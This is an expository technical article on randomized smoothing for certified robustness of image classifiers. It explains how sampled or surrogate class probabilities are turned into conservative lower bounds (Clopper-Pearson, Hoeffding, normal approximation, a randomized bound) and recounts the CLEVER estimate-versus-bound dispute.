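# Conservative lower bounds for certified robustness radii computed from samples or learned surrogates

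## How a class probability becomes a certified radius

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of a given input, called the certified radius. It works with classifiers of any design, including very large neural networks. A short formula converts a class probability into the radius. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on an estimate, and an estimate that is too high produces a radius that is too large. The usual precaution is to replace the estimate with a lower bound that is below the true probability with high confidence. How to compute this bound depends on where the estimate came from.

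Adversarial perturbations are changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still describe modern classifiers as sensitive to such changes. Many proposed defences worked only until someone designed a stronger attack. This motivates the use of certificates, which are proofs that cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those that no known attack would find.

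The usual measure of a perturbation δ's size is its ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each.

### The smoothed classifier

The starting point is an ordinary trained classifier f, the base classifier, which takes an input x and returns one class. Add Gaussian noise to x, meaning an independent random amount for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then run f on the noisy copy. A second draw of the noise may lead f to a different class, so at any given x each class has some probability of being the answer. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the highest probability:

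g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The probability of that winning class is the top-class probability, p_A, and the probability of the runner-up is p_B. Suppose f returns "dog" on 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph and "wolf" on 6%. Then g returns "dog", p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.06.

Smoothing helps because a small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the class probabilities cannot change much. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, which is about 300 times the radius in the example that follows.

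### The theorem and its two formulas

Earlier authors had already proved robustness guarantees for smoothing, but with smaller radii than the method deserves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight version for Gaussian noise. If p_A is larger than p_B at x, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

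R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the value of z for which Φ(z) = p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The value grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The theorem holds for any f, which matters because nobody knows which regularity assumptions a modern network satisfies. Every conservative correction relies on the fact that the theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, as long as the lower bound is at least the upper bound.

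A simpler formula needs only p_A. All the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive only when p_A is above 1/2. For the photograph of the dog, with σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A perturbation of that size could change a single pixel value by some 82 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by about 8 steps each.

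The simpler formula gives a slightly smaller radius than the two-probability formula, which yields about 0.35 for the same photograph with p_B = 0.06. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the simpler formula never gives the larger radius, and that the two-probability formula can certify an input even when p_A is below 1/2. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.20 and σ = 0.25, it gives a radius of about 0.09, while the simpler formula gives no certificate. But it requires simultaneous bounds on several probabilities, which are harder to compute correctly. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler formula because they had observed that the probability outside the top class tends to go mostly to one runner-up, so 1 − p_A is close to p_B. The simpler formula has since become the standard choice.

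### Why the inverse normal function appears

The formula comes from considering the worst case for f. We know only that f returns the top class, A, on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the worst case is the classifier that fits this description and returns A least often on the noisy copies of x + δ.

That worst classifier must return A on some region that contains a share p_A of the original cloud. To make A as unlikely as possible in the shifted cloud, the region should consist of points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of the shifted density to the original at a point z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + a constant), so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This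 argument is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test between two distributions.

What remains is a problem in one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds a share p_A of the original cloud must have its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The share of the cloud still inside is then

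Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and it stays above one half exactly as long as the centre has not reached the boundary. So the certified radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary of the worst classifier that fits p_A. In the running example the share begins at 0.9. A perturbation of size 0.2 can bring it down to 0.68, one of size 0.32 to one half, and one of size 0.4 to 0.37, at which point g may return another class.

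No larger radius can be certified from p_A alone, because f could be the half-space classifier. When f is a two-class linear classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals the distance from x to the decision boundary.

For other classifiers, the true safe distance can be much larger than the formula's radius. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case on a line, with σ = 1. Their f returns class −1 on an interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. Slightly under half of the noise around zero lands in the interval, and even less of the noise around any other point does. So g returns 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change it, yet p_A at zero is barely above 1/2 and the formula gives a radius close to zero.

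Real networks seem to leave less slack than that. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at correctly classified inputs that they had certified. They found a perturbation that changed the answer for 17% of these inputs within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. The true shares may be higher, because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists. The slack therefore does not justify an inflated radius, since many inputs may have very little of it and the certificate does not show which ones.

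### Where the probability comes from, and what it costs

The probability p_A is the share of a Gaussian cloud that falls inside the region where f returns class A. This share has a closed formula for a linear classifier but not for a neural network on images, where the region has an intricate shape in a space of many thousands of dimensions.

The standard method estimates p_A by sampling. Each noisy evaluation adds newly drawn noise to the input, runs f on the result and records the class. The fraction of evaluations that return class A is the estimate, and a statistical bound (normally the Clopper-Pearson bound for binomial counts) then lowers it to allow for sampling error.

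Certifying a radius takes many noisy evaluations of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100 to guess the top class at each input and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took 110 seconds for an ImageNet image and 15 seconds for a much smaller CIFAR-10 image. Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy evaluations, so nearly all of the computing time goes into the certificate. Larger radii require more evaluations. Even if every noisy evaluation returns the same class, certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 of them.

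*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the 110-second figure that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours on that card. Newer hardware has not solved the problem, because the networks have grown too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image, again at 100,000 samples, with a vision transformer and NVIDIA A100 data-centre processors available. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, a compact CIFAR-10 network needed 691 seconds per image. These times are too long for a vehicle or robot that must certify its decisions as it makes them.

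A surrogate network can avoid the computation of sampling at each new input. It takes only the clean input and predicts the class probabilities that sampling would have estimated. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate on class counts they had sampled in advance. For CIFAR-10, they report that the time for ordinary certification rose to about 11.5 seconds at 100,000 samples, while the surrogate's time stayed constant and was nearly 600 times shorter. Park and colleagues used the same idea in RRISE, where a single pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 noisy evaluations.

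The surrogate top probability, q_A, is the largest class probability that the surrogate outputs at an input. It replaces the sampled fraction as an estimate of p_A. We can use the number of trials at an input to compute a margin of error for the sampled fraction, but we can't do this for q_A because the surrogate produces it without any trials at the new input.

### When a certificate is valid

Whatever the source of the estimate, a certificate is valid if the radius it reports exceeds the true radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with probability at most α, the failure level. Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, this is equivalent to requiring that the number used in the formula exceed p_A with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so at each input the noise draws had at most one chance in a thousand of producing a false certificate.

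The standard is deliberately asymmetric. A number far below p_A certifies less robustness than the classifier has, but the certificate is still true, whereas a number even slightly above p_A can make it false. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' terms, a certificate should be sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is stable. It need not be complete, so an input without a certificate may also be stable.

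If the lower bound on p_A is not above 1/2, the formula gives no positive radius and the procedure abstains, reporting no certificate for that input. This can happen because no class has probability above 1/2 under noise, because a majority class exists but there were too few samples to establish it, or because the small first sample picked out the wrong class. Abstaining never makes a certificate false, but a method that often abstains is of little use.

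Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test inputs that the method classifies correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The theorem holds however f was trained, but certified accuracy depends heavily on the training, because a network trained without noisy images gives no class a clear majority on them. For ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.25, Lin and colleagues found a certified accuracy of 51.8% when the training images of f had included noise and 4.8% when they had not.

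These certified accuracies are approximate, because each certificate in the count has a small chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. For the 49% they measured on 500 images, it gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48.2% with 99% confidence, so the difference hardly matters at α = 0.001.

The correction assumes that the true failure probability does not exceed the stated level. Certified accuracy does not reveal when this assumption is false, and a method that overestimates p_A scores better because it abstains less and reports larger radii. Comparing two methods on certified accuracy is therefore informative only if the certificates of both are valid.

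## Why an estimated probability cannot go straight into the formula

Suppose f returns "dog" on 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. Putting the observed frequency of 0.99 into σΦ⁻¹(p_A) would give a radius of 2.33σ, but a certificate needs a number that is almost never above p_A. The observed frequency is an unbiased estimate, which means that it averages out to exactly p_A over many repetitions, and it is above p_A in about half of them.

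### How often the plug-in radius is too large

Each noisy evaluation independently either returns the top class (a hit) or does not (a miss), so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. If p_A is exactly 0.99 for some input, a run of 1,000 evaluations has 10 misses on average, but 46% of runs have fewer. In those runs the hit frequency is above 0.99, so the plug-in radius, which is computed from that frequency, is larger than the true radius. By comparison, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses a failure level of 0.1%.

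More evaluations do not prevent overstated radii. With 100,000 evaluations, the share of overstated radii rises to almost 50%, because the observed frequency then hardly ever equals p_A exactly. The typical overstatement becomes ten times smaller, but a certificate is false even if its radius is only slightly too large.

When the top class's probability is near one half, the plug-in method can also certify the wrong class. Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. In about a quarter of runs of 1,000 evaluations, the less probable class gets more than half of the answers. The method then reports a small positive radius for a class that g does not return even at x.

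### How the formula magnifies the error

How much an error in the probability matters depends on the slope of Φ⁻¹. Since Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p, differentiating both sides gives the slope of the radius:

dR/dp = σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Far from the centre the curve is very low, so the boundary has to move a long way to take in a little more probability. The slope therefore grows without limit as p approaches 1.

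The frequency itself becomes more precise near 1, since its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). This does not make up for the steeper slope, as the values for 1,000 evaluations show:

| True p_A | True radius | Slope of the radius | Standard deviation of the frequency | Approximate error in the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ | 0.016 | 0.04σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 0.009 | 0.05σ |
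| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ | 0.003 | 0.12σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 0.001 | 0.30σ |

The last column is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation. The plug-in radius is least reliable for the inputs with the largest radii, which are the ones that make a smoothed classifier look good.

For the earlier input with p_A = 0.99, 995 or more of the 1,000 evaluations are hits in 6.6% of runs. With exactly 995 hits, the estimated probability is 0.995 and the plug-in radius is 2.58σ, while the true radius is 2.33σ. Overestimating the probability by half a percentage point therefore overestimates the radius by 11%. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound for 995 hits, at α = 0.001, is about 0.9836, which gives a radius of 2.14σ, 8% below the true radius.

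With σ = 0.25, the plug-in certificate covers perturbations up to 0.64, but the true radius is 0.58. If f is the half-space classifier from the worst-case argument, a perturbation of size 0.6 in the right direction changes g's prediction, even though it is within the certified radius. The lower bound gives a radius of 0.53, which does not cover this perturbation.

Underestimating the probability changes the radius less than overestimating it by the same amount, because Φ⁻¹ curves upwards for probabilities above one half. With 985 hits the plug-in radius is 2.17σ, which is 0.16σ too small, while with 995 hits it is 0.25σ too large.

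The worst case is a sample with no misses. The frequency is then 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so the plug-in method certifies that no perturbation can change the answer. The theorem allows an infinite radius only if f returns the same class almost everywhere, which a thousand matching answers do not establish. If p_A is 0.999, the true radius is 3.09σ, but 37% of runs with 1,000 evaluations contain no miss and so give an infinite radius. For such a run, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a radius of 2.46σ.

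### What an error in each direction costs

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, frames certification as a hypothesis test of whether an input is robust at a given radius. A type-1 error is claiming robustness when the input is not robust at that radius, and α is the permitted probability of this error. A type-2 error is failing to recognise that the input is robust. Standard practice fixes α and the number of evaluations, and the probability of a type-2 error follows from those choices.

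A conservative lower bound guards against overstating the radius. This protection is needed because someone who relies on a certificate has no further check that would catch an overstated radius. If the radius is understated, more evaluations can recover part of the difference.

The lower bound can still understate the radius considerably. If exactly 990 of 1,000 evaluations are hits, the lower bound is about 0.976 and the radius is 1.98σ, 15% below the true 2.33σ. With 99,000 hits in 100,000, the radius is 2.29σ, less than 2% below the true value. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer evaluations than usual commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence, and they argue that this loss is often acceptable.

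For very robust inputs, the gap between the true radius and the certified radius can grow without limit. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this undercertification and illustrates it with a flat decision boundary, where the true radius is the distance to the boundary. With σ = 1, the certified radius stops growing once the boundary is about 4 away, because beyond that distance the sample very probably contains only hits.

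Because of these losses, the aim is the highest lower bound that still meets the failure level α.

### Why a bound on the probability is enough

A lower bound L on p_A gives a valid certified radius even where Φ⁻¹ is steep. Because the formula is increasing, σΦ⁻¹(L) is at most the true radius exactly when L is at most p_A. This holds at p_A = 0.999 as well as at 0.6. The steep slope can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one, but not larger.

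Although the observed frequency is an unbiased estimate of the probability, the plug-in radius is biased because the formula curves upward. Its average is infinite, since a sample without misses gives an infinite radius and always has some probability of occurring.

The argument does not depend on how L was obtained. Park and colleagues use the same step for their surrogate, so their only remaining problem is to find a lower bound on p_A from the surrogate's output.

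### CLEVER, an estimate in the place of a bound

A year before the tight theorem for Gaussian smoothing appeared, researchers argued over the difference between a bound and an estimate of one. The dispute concerned CLEVER, a robustness score that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed for networks without smoothing. CLEVER estimates a similar quantity, a distance within which no perturbation changes the network's answer.

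The starting point is a valid theorem about the margin m, which is the network's score for the class it predicts minus its score for a rival class. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance within a ball around the input, then no perturbation that stays inside the ball and is smaller than m/K can reduce the margin to zero, so the rival cannot overtake. K is the local Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable network, it equals the largest norm of the margin's gradient in the ball.

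Finding this maximum exactly would require searching a ball in thousands of dimensions, so Weng and colleagues sampled it. For each input and rival class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, computed the gradient at every point and kept the largest norm in each batch. Under extreme value theory, the distribution of a sample's maximum can approach only one of three families as the sample grows. Weng and colleagues fitted the family with a finite upper end point to the 500 maxima and used the fitted end point as K. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

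If the estimate of K is too low, the score is too high. The fitted distributions passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but passing does not show that a distribution's end point is at least as large as the true maximum. No step in the procedure limits the probability that the end point is too low.

Some scores in the original experiments cannot be lower bounds. A successful attack proves that the true safe distance is no larger than the perturbation it used, so any score above that size is too high. Weng and colleagues made this comparison for three ImageNet networks, using a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner. For Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the successful perturbation on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the rival class. For the other two networks, it did so on at most 4%. Weng and colleagues considered the score accurate for most images and noted that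 the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. But for a simple CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as the rival, the average score was 0.60, more than twice the average successful perturbation of 0.26.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His example starts with a network that is easy to fool and adds a staircase function in front of it, which rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels per unit interval. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, which a random point almost surely misses, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore scores the network as if it were constant, and thus extremely robust.

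The theorem behind CLEVER requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The resulting function satisfies the theorem's condition, and narrowing the ramps can make the probability of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small. He added that rounding inside a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in the same way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

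*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied later that year that the score is a tool for network designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can differentiate only the network behind it. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, reducing the colour depth from 8 bits to 3. With a random rival class, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.26, so the rounding no longer inflated it. The documentation of their code, which IBM also hosts, calls Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". It says the argument about computer rounding fails because standard software calculates gradients by the rules of calculus, not from small differences in the output.

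This handles the staircase well when the designer knows it is there. The general objection still applies, because the repaired procedure estimates a maximum from samples and does not limit the probability of estimating it too low. According to the documentation, the scores are only "(usually)" smaller than the perturbations that attacks find. That may be enough for comparing two networks, but a certificate needs a stated failure level.

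Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but it can have a confidence level because p_A is an average, whereas K is a maximum. A region that contains one millionth of the noise can change p_A by at most one millionth, so missing it in every sample does little harm. The same region could contain the steepest gradient and determine K by itself. The number of samples that f assigns to class A also follows a binomial distribution, whatever the internal structure of f, so the probability of a misleading sample can be calculated. The Clopper-Pearson bound is based on this calculation. No such calculation is available for a surrogate's output, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their surrogate's radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test examples.

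## The Clopper-Pearson bound and the certification algorithm

The hits in n noisy evaluations are like the heads in n tosses of a biased coin. In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a method that turns the number of heads into a lower bound on the coin's chance of heads. The method works for any bias and any number of tosses.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose k of n noisy evaluations are hits. Take any candidate value p and calculate how often n evaluations would produce k or more hits if p were the true probability. If the answer is below α, the observed count would be a rare accident under p, so we reject p. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the smallest value that survives:

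L(k) = the smallest p for which P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) ≥ α,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of hits in n independent trials with hit probability p. High counts become more likely as p grows, so the rule rejects every value below L(k) and none above it. The tail probability also changes continuously with p, so it equals α at L(k) itself. With no hits at all, L(0) = 0.

With 990 hits in 1,000 evaluations and α = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A is about 0.976, the value at which the probability of at least 990 hits is 0.1%. If p_A were 0.98, about 1% of runs would have that many hits, so we don't reject 0.98. If p_A were 0.97, only about two runs in 100,000 would, so we reject 0.97.

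Software usually finds L(k) as a quantile of a beta distribution. To see the connection, draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and count a number as a hit if it is at most p. There are k or more hits exactly when the k-th smallest number is at most p. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), so

P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) = P(Beta(k, n − k + 1) ≤ p).

Setting this equal to α makes L(k) the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). Cohen and colleagues compute it with a standard Python routine for two-sided intervals. The routine splits its failure level equally between the two ends, so they pass it 2α and keep only the lower end.

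### Why the bound holds, and why it is conservative

The bound is false when L(k) exceeds the true p_A. This happens exactly when the rule rejects p_A, meaning k is high enough that P(Bin(n, p_A) ≥ k) is below α. Let k* be the smallest such k. The bound is false exactly when the number of hits is at least k*. Since the number of hits follows Bin(n, p_A), the probability of this is P(Bin(n, p_A) ≥ k*), which is below α by the choice of k*. If even n hits are not enough to reject p_A, the bound is never false.

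Statisticians call the bound exact because this proof uses no approximation. The failure level describes how often the procedure errs over repeated draws of the noise. After any one draw, the bound is either true or false.

Voráček points out that "exact" is a misleading name, because the bound usually fails less often than α allows. The n + 1 possible counts give only n + 1 possible bounds, while p_A can take any value between 0 and 1. His smallest example has n = 2 and α = 0.05, where the bounds for zero, one and two hits are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true probability is 0.1, the bound is false only after two hits, which happens 1% of the time rather than the allowed 5%. If the true probability is above 0.224, the bound is never false.

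The failure rate also falls below α at realistic sample sizes. For an input with p_A = 0.99, 1,000 evaluations and α = 0.001, the lower bound exceeds p_A only if there is at most one miss. This happens in 0.048% of runs, about half of what α permits. Including runs with two misses would raise the failure rate to 0.27%, so a fixed rule cannot include them.

### The steps of CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues use the bound in their CERTIFY algorithm, which takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure level α.

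1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and note the most frequent class, ĉ.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many of them return ĉ. Call this count k.
3. Compute the lower bound L(k) at failure level α.
4. If L(k) is above 1/2, return the class ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L(k)). Otherwise abstain.

For the photograph with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the true radius is 0.320. If 900 of 1,000 evaluations in the second step return "dog", CERTIFY reports a radius of about 0.28. With 90,000 of 100,000, it reports about 0.316.

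With probability at least 1 − α over the second set of noise draws, L(k) is at most the true probability of ĉ. When this bound holds and L(k) is above 1/2, ĉ has more than half of the probability, so g returns ĉ and the robustness theorem applies with L(k) in place of p_A.

The first sample therefore does not have to find the right class. If ĉ is wrong, its true probability is at most 1/2, and CERTIFY can certify it only if the lower bound exceeds that probability, so a wrong guess almost always leads to an abstention. Cohen and colleagues could set n₀ to only 100 because f tends to put most of its probability on one class.

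The plug-in method often certified the wrong class in the earlier example of two classes with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. With the same 1,000 evaluations, CERTIFY needs at least 550 hits for L(k) to exceed 1/2. The less probable class gets that many in fewer than one run in 10,000, and the more probable class in only 0.6% of runs. CERTIFY therefore abstains on this input almost every time, and certifying it would take many more evaluations.

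### Why the two samples must be separate

The coverage proof treats k as the count of a class named in advance, so it does not apply when the same sample is used to choose the class and bound its probability. Reusing the sample would avoid the first n₀ evaluations, but k would then be the largest of several counts. That count is more likely to be too high, because a class is more likely to come first when it gets extra hits by chance.

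Suppose that 100 classes each have probability 0.01 and that we evaluate f 1,000 times. The lower bound for a class chosen beforehand exceeds 0.01 in fewer than 0.1% of runs, but the lower bound for the class with the highest count exceeds 0.01 in about 6% of runs, because any of the 100 classes could have a misleadingly high count.

Using the same samples to choose the class and bound its probability raises the failure probability. The simple radius formula limits this increase because it certifies only when the bound is above 1/2, and few classes can have probabilities near 1/2. If two classes each have probability exactly 1/2, either may win by a misleading margin, so the failure probability is twice that of a class chosen in advance. It never exceeds 2α, regardless of the number of classes. Using separate samples removes this factor of two and requires 100 extra evaluations, for a total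 of 100,100.

### A certificate for g is not a certificate for every sampled answer

CERTIFY's guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can compute exactly. To estimate g's prediction for an input, Cohen and colleagues use a second algorithm, PREDICT, which runs f on n fresh noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. PREDICT abstains if the difference could plausibly have arisen by chance between two equally likely classes. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α.

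An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but may be able to make PREDICT abstain. Near the edge of the radius, the top class may have barely more than half of the probability, and a moderate number of samples cannot then establish which class leads. Abstention is uncommon on ordinary ImageNet images. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 evaluations, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of their theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the top class leads by a fixed margin.

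### The ceiling when every evaluation agrees

The best possible sample has n hits in n evaluations. The tail probability P(Bin(n, p) ≥ n) is then pⁿ, and solving pⁿ = α gives

L(n) = α^(1/n).

No certificate from n evaluations can have a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. For α = 0.001, the ceilings are:

| Evaluations n | Highest lower bound | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
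|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

No other fixed rule can raise this ceiling. Suppose a rule reported a bound B above α^(1/n) after n hits. If the true probability p were between α^(1/n) and B, all n samples would be hits with probability pⁿ, which is more than α, and the reported bound would then be false.

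The ceiling explains why certified accuracy in published results falls gradually with the radius and then drops to zero. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, 29% of images had a certificate at radius 1.5 and none had one at radius 2.0. With 100,000 evaluations, the ceiling at that noise level is 1.91.

The largest certifiable radius grows very slowly with the sample size n. For large n, the bound α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, which is 1 − 6.9/n at α = 0.001. A tenfold increase in n shrinks the gap between the bound and 1 about tenfold, but far out in the tail of the normal distribution this adds only a fraction of σ to the radius. Solving α^(1/n) = Φ(4) gives about 218,000 evaluations for a radius of 4σ, so the figure of 100,000 from Cohen and colleagues is correct only to an order of magnitude. A radius of 5σ needs about 24 million evaluations.

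By contrast, a stricter failure level reduces the maximum certifiable radius only slightly. With 100,000 evaluations, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the normal approximation

Two other ways of computing a lower bound appear in most statistics courses. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a fixed margin from the observed frequency p̂:

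L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's bound is valid for every p_A and every n. But its margin is set for the most variable case, p_A = 1/2, so it does not shrink when almost all evaluations agree. With 1,000 evaluations the margin is 0.059, so 990 hits give a lower bound of 0.931 and a radius of about 1.5σ, while Clopper-Pearson gives a radius of 1.98σ. When all of 100,000 evaluations agree, Hoeffding gives 2.52σ and Clopper-Pearson gives 3.81σ.

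The difference comes from how fast the uncertainty falls near 1. For a sample without misses, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 6.9/n below 1, and Hoeffding's is about 1.86/√n below 1. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful in smoothing when f returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, because there are then no hits to count and the binomial argument does not apply. Delattre and colleagues list it among the suitable bounds for such classifiers.

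The normal approximation adapts the margin to the data. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation:

L = p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

with z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. Its justification is that a binomial distribution looks like a normal one when there are many hits and many misses. Near p_A = 1 there are few misses, the distribution is lopsided, and a lucky sample with few misses also makes the estimated standard deviation too small. After a sample with no misses, the margin is zero, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite.

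The probability that each bound is false can be calculated from the binomial distribution. For 1,000 evaluations and a permitted failure level of 0.1%, it is:

| True p_A | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.27% | 0.09% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0 | 0 |

The normal approximation is nearly valid when the certified radius is close to zero, but it fails when the radius is large. A larger sample only moves the failure to values of p_A closer to 1. With 100,000 evaluations and p_A = 0.99999, the approximation still gives an infinite radius in 37% of runs. For 990 hits in 1,000 evaluations, it gives 2.06σ, only slightly more than Clopper-Pearson's 1.98σ, so accepting the risk of an invalid bound gains little.

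### A randomized bound that uses the whole failure level

Voráček recovers what Clopper-Pearson loses to discreteness by adding one random number. Draw W uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the sample, and define the lower bound as the smallest p for which

P(Bin(n, p) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, p) = k) ≥ α.

With W = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound. A smaller W gives less weight to the outcome of exactly k hits, so the left side is smaller at every p, the rule rejects more low values, and the bound can only go up. As W approaches 0, the bound approaches the ordinary one for k + 1 hits.

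The failure probability is now exactly α, as the input with p_A = 0.99 and 1,000 evaluations illustrates. The ordinary bound is false after zero misses or one, which together have probability 0.048%. The randomized bound is also false after exactly two misses if W is below about 0.24. Two misses have probability 0.22%, so this adds 0.052% and brings the total to α = 0.1%. Interpolating between fixed bounds in this way goes back to W. L. Stevens in 1950.

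Voráček proves that no valid bound excludes any given value below p_A more often than this one. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which also underlies the radius formula. On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.12, he found the greatest improvement at the largest radii, where the ordinary bound produces the sudden drop in certified accuracy.

The gain from randomization is usually small. If all of 100,000 evaluations agree, the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n). Half of the draws of W then give a radius above 3.84σ and a tenth give one above 3.91σ, compared with the fixed ceiling of 3.81σ. If W is at most α, every p below 1 fails the condition, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. This is consistent with the guarantee because it happens for only one in a thousand such samples, but a user may prefer to cap the radius, which cannot make a certificate false. The guarantee covers a single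 draw of W, so it no longer holds if the user draws again after a disappointing result.

### Bounding several classes at once

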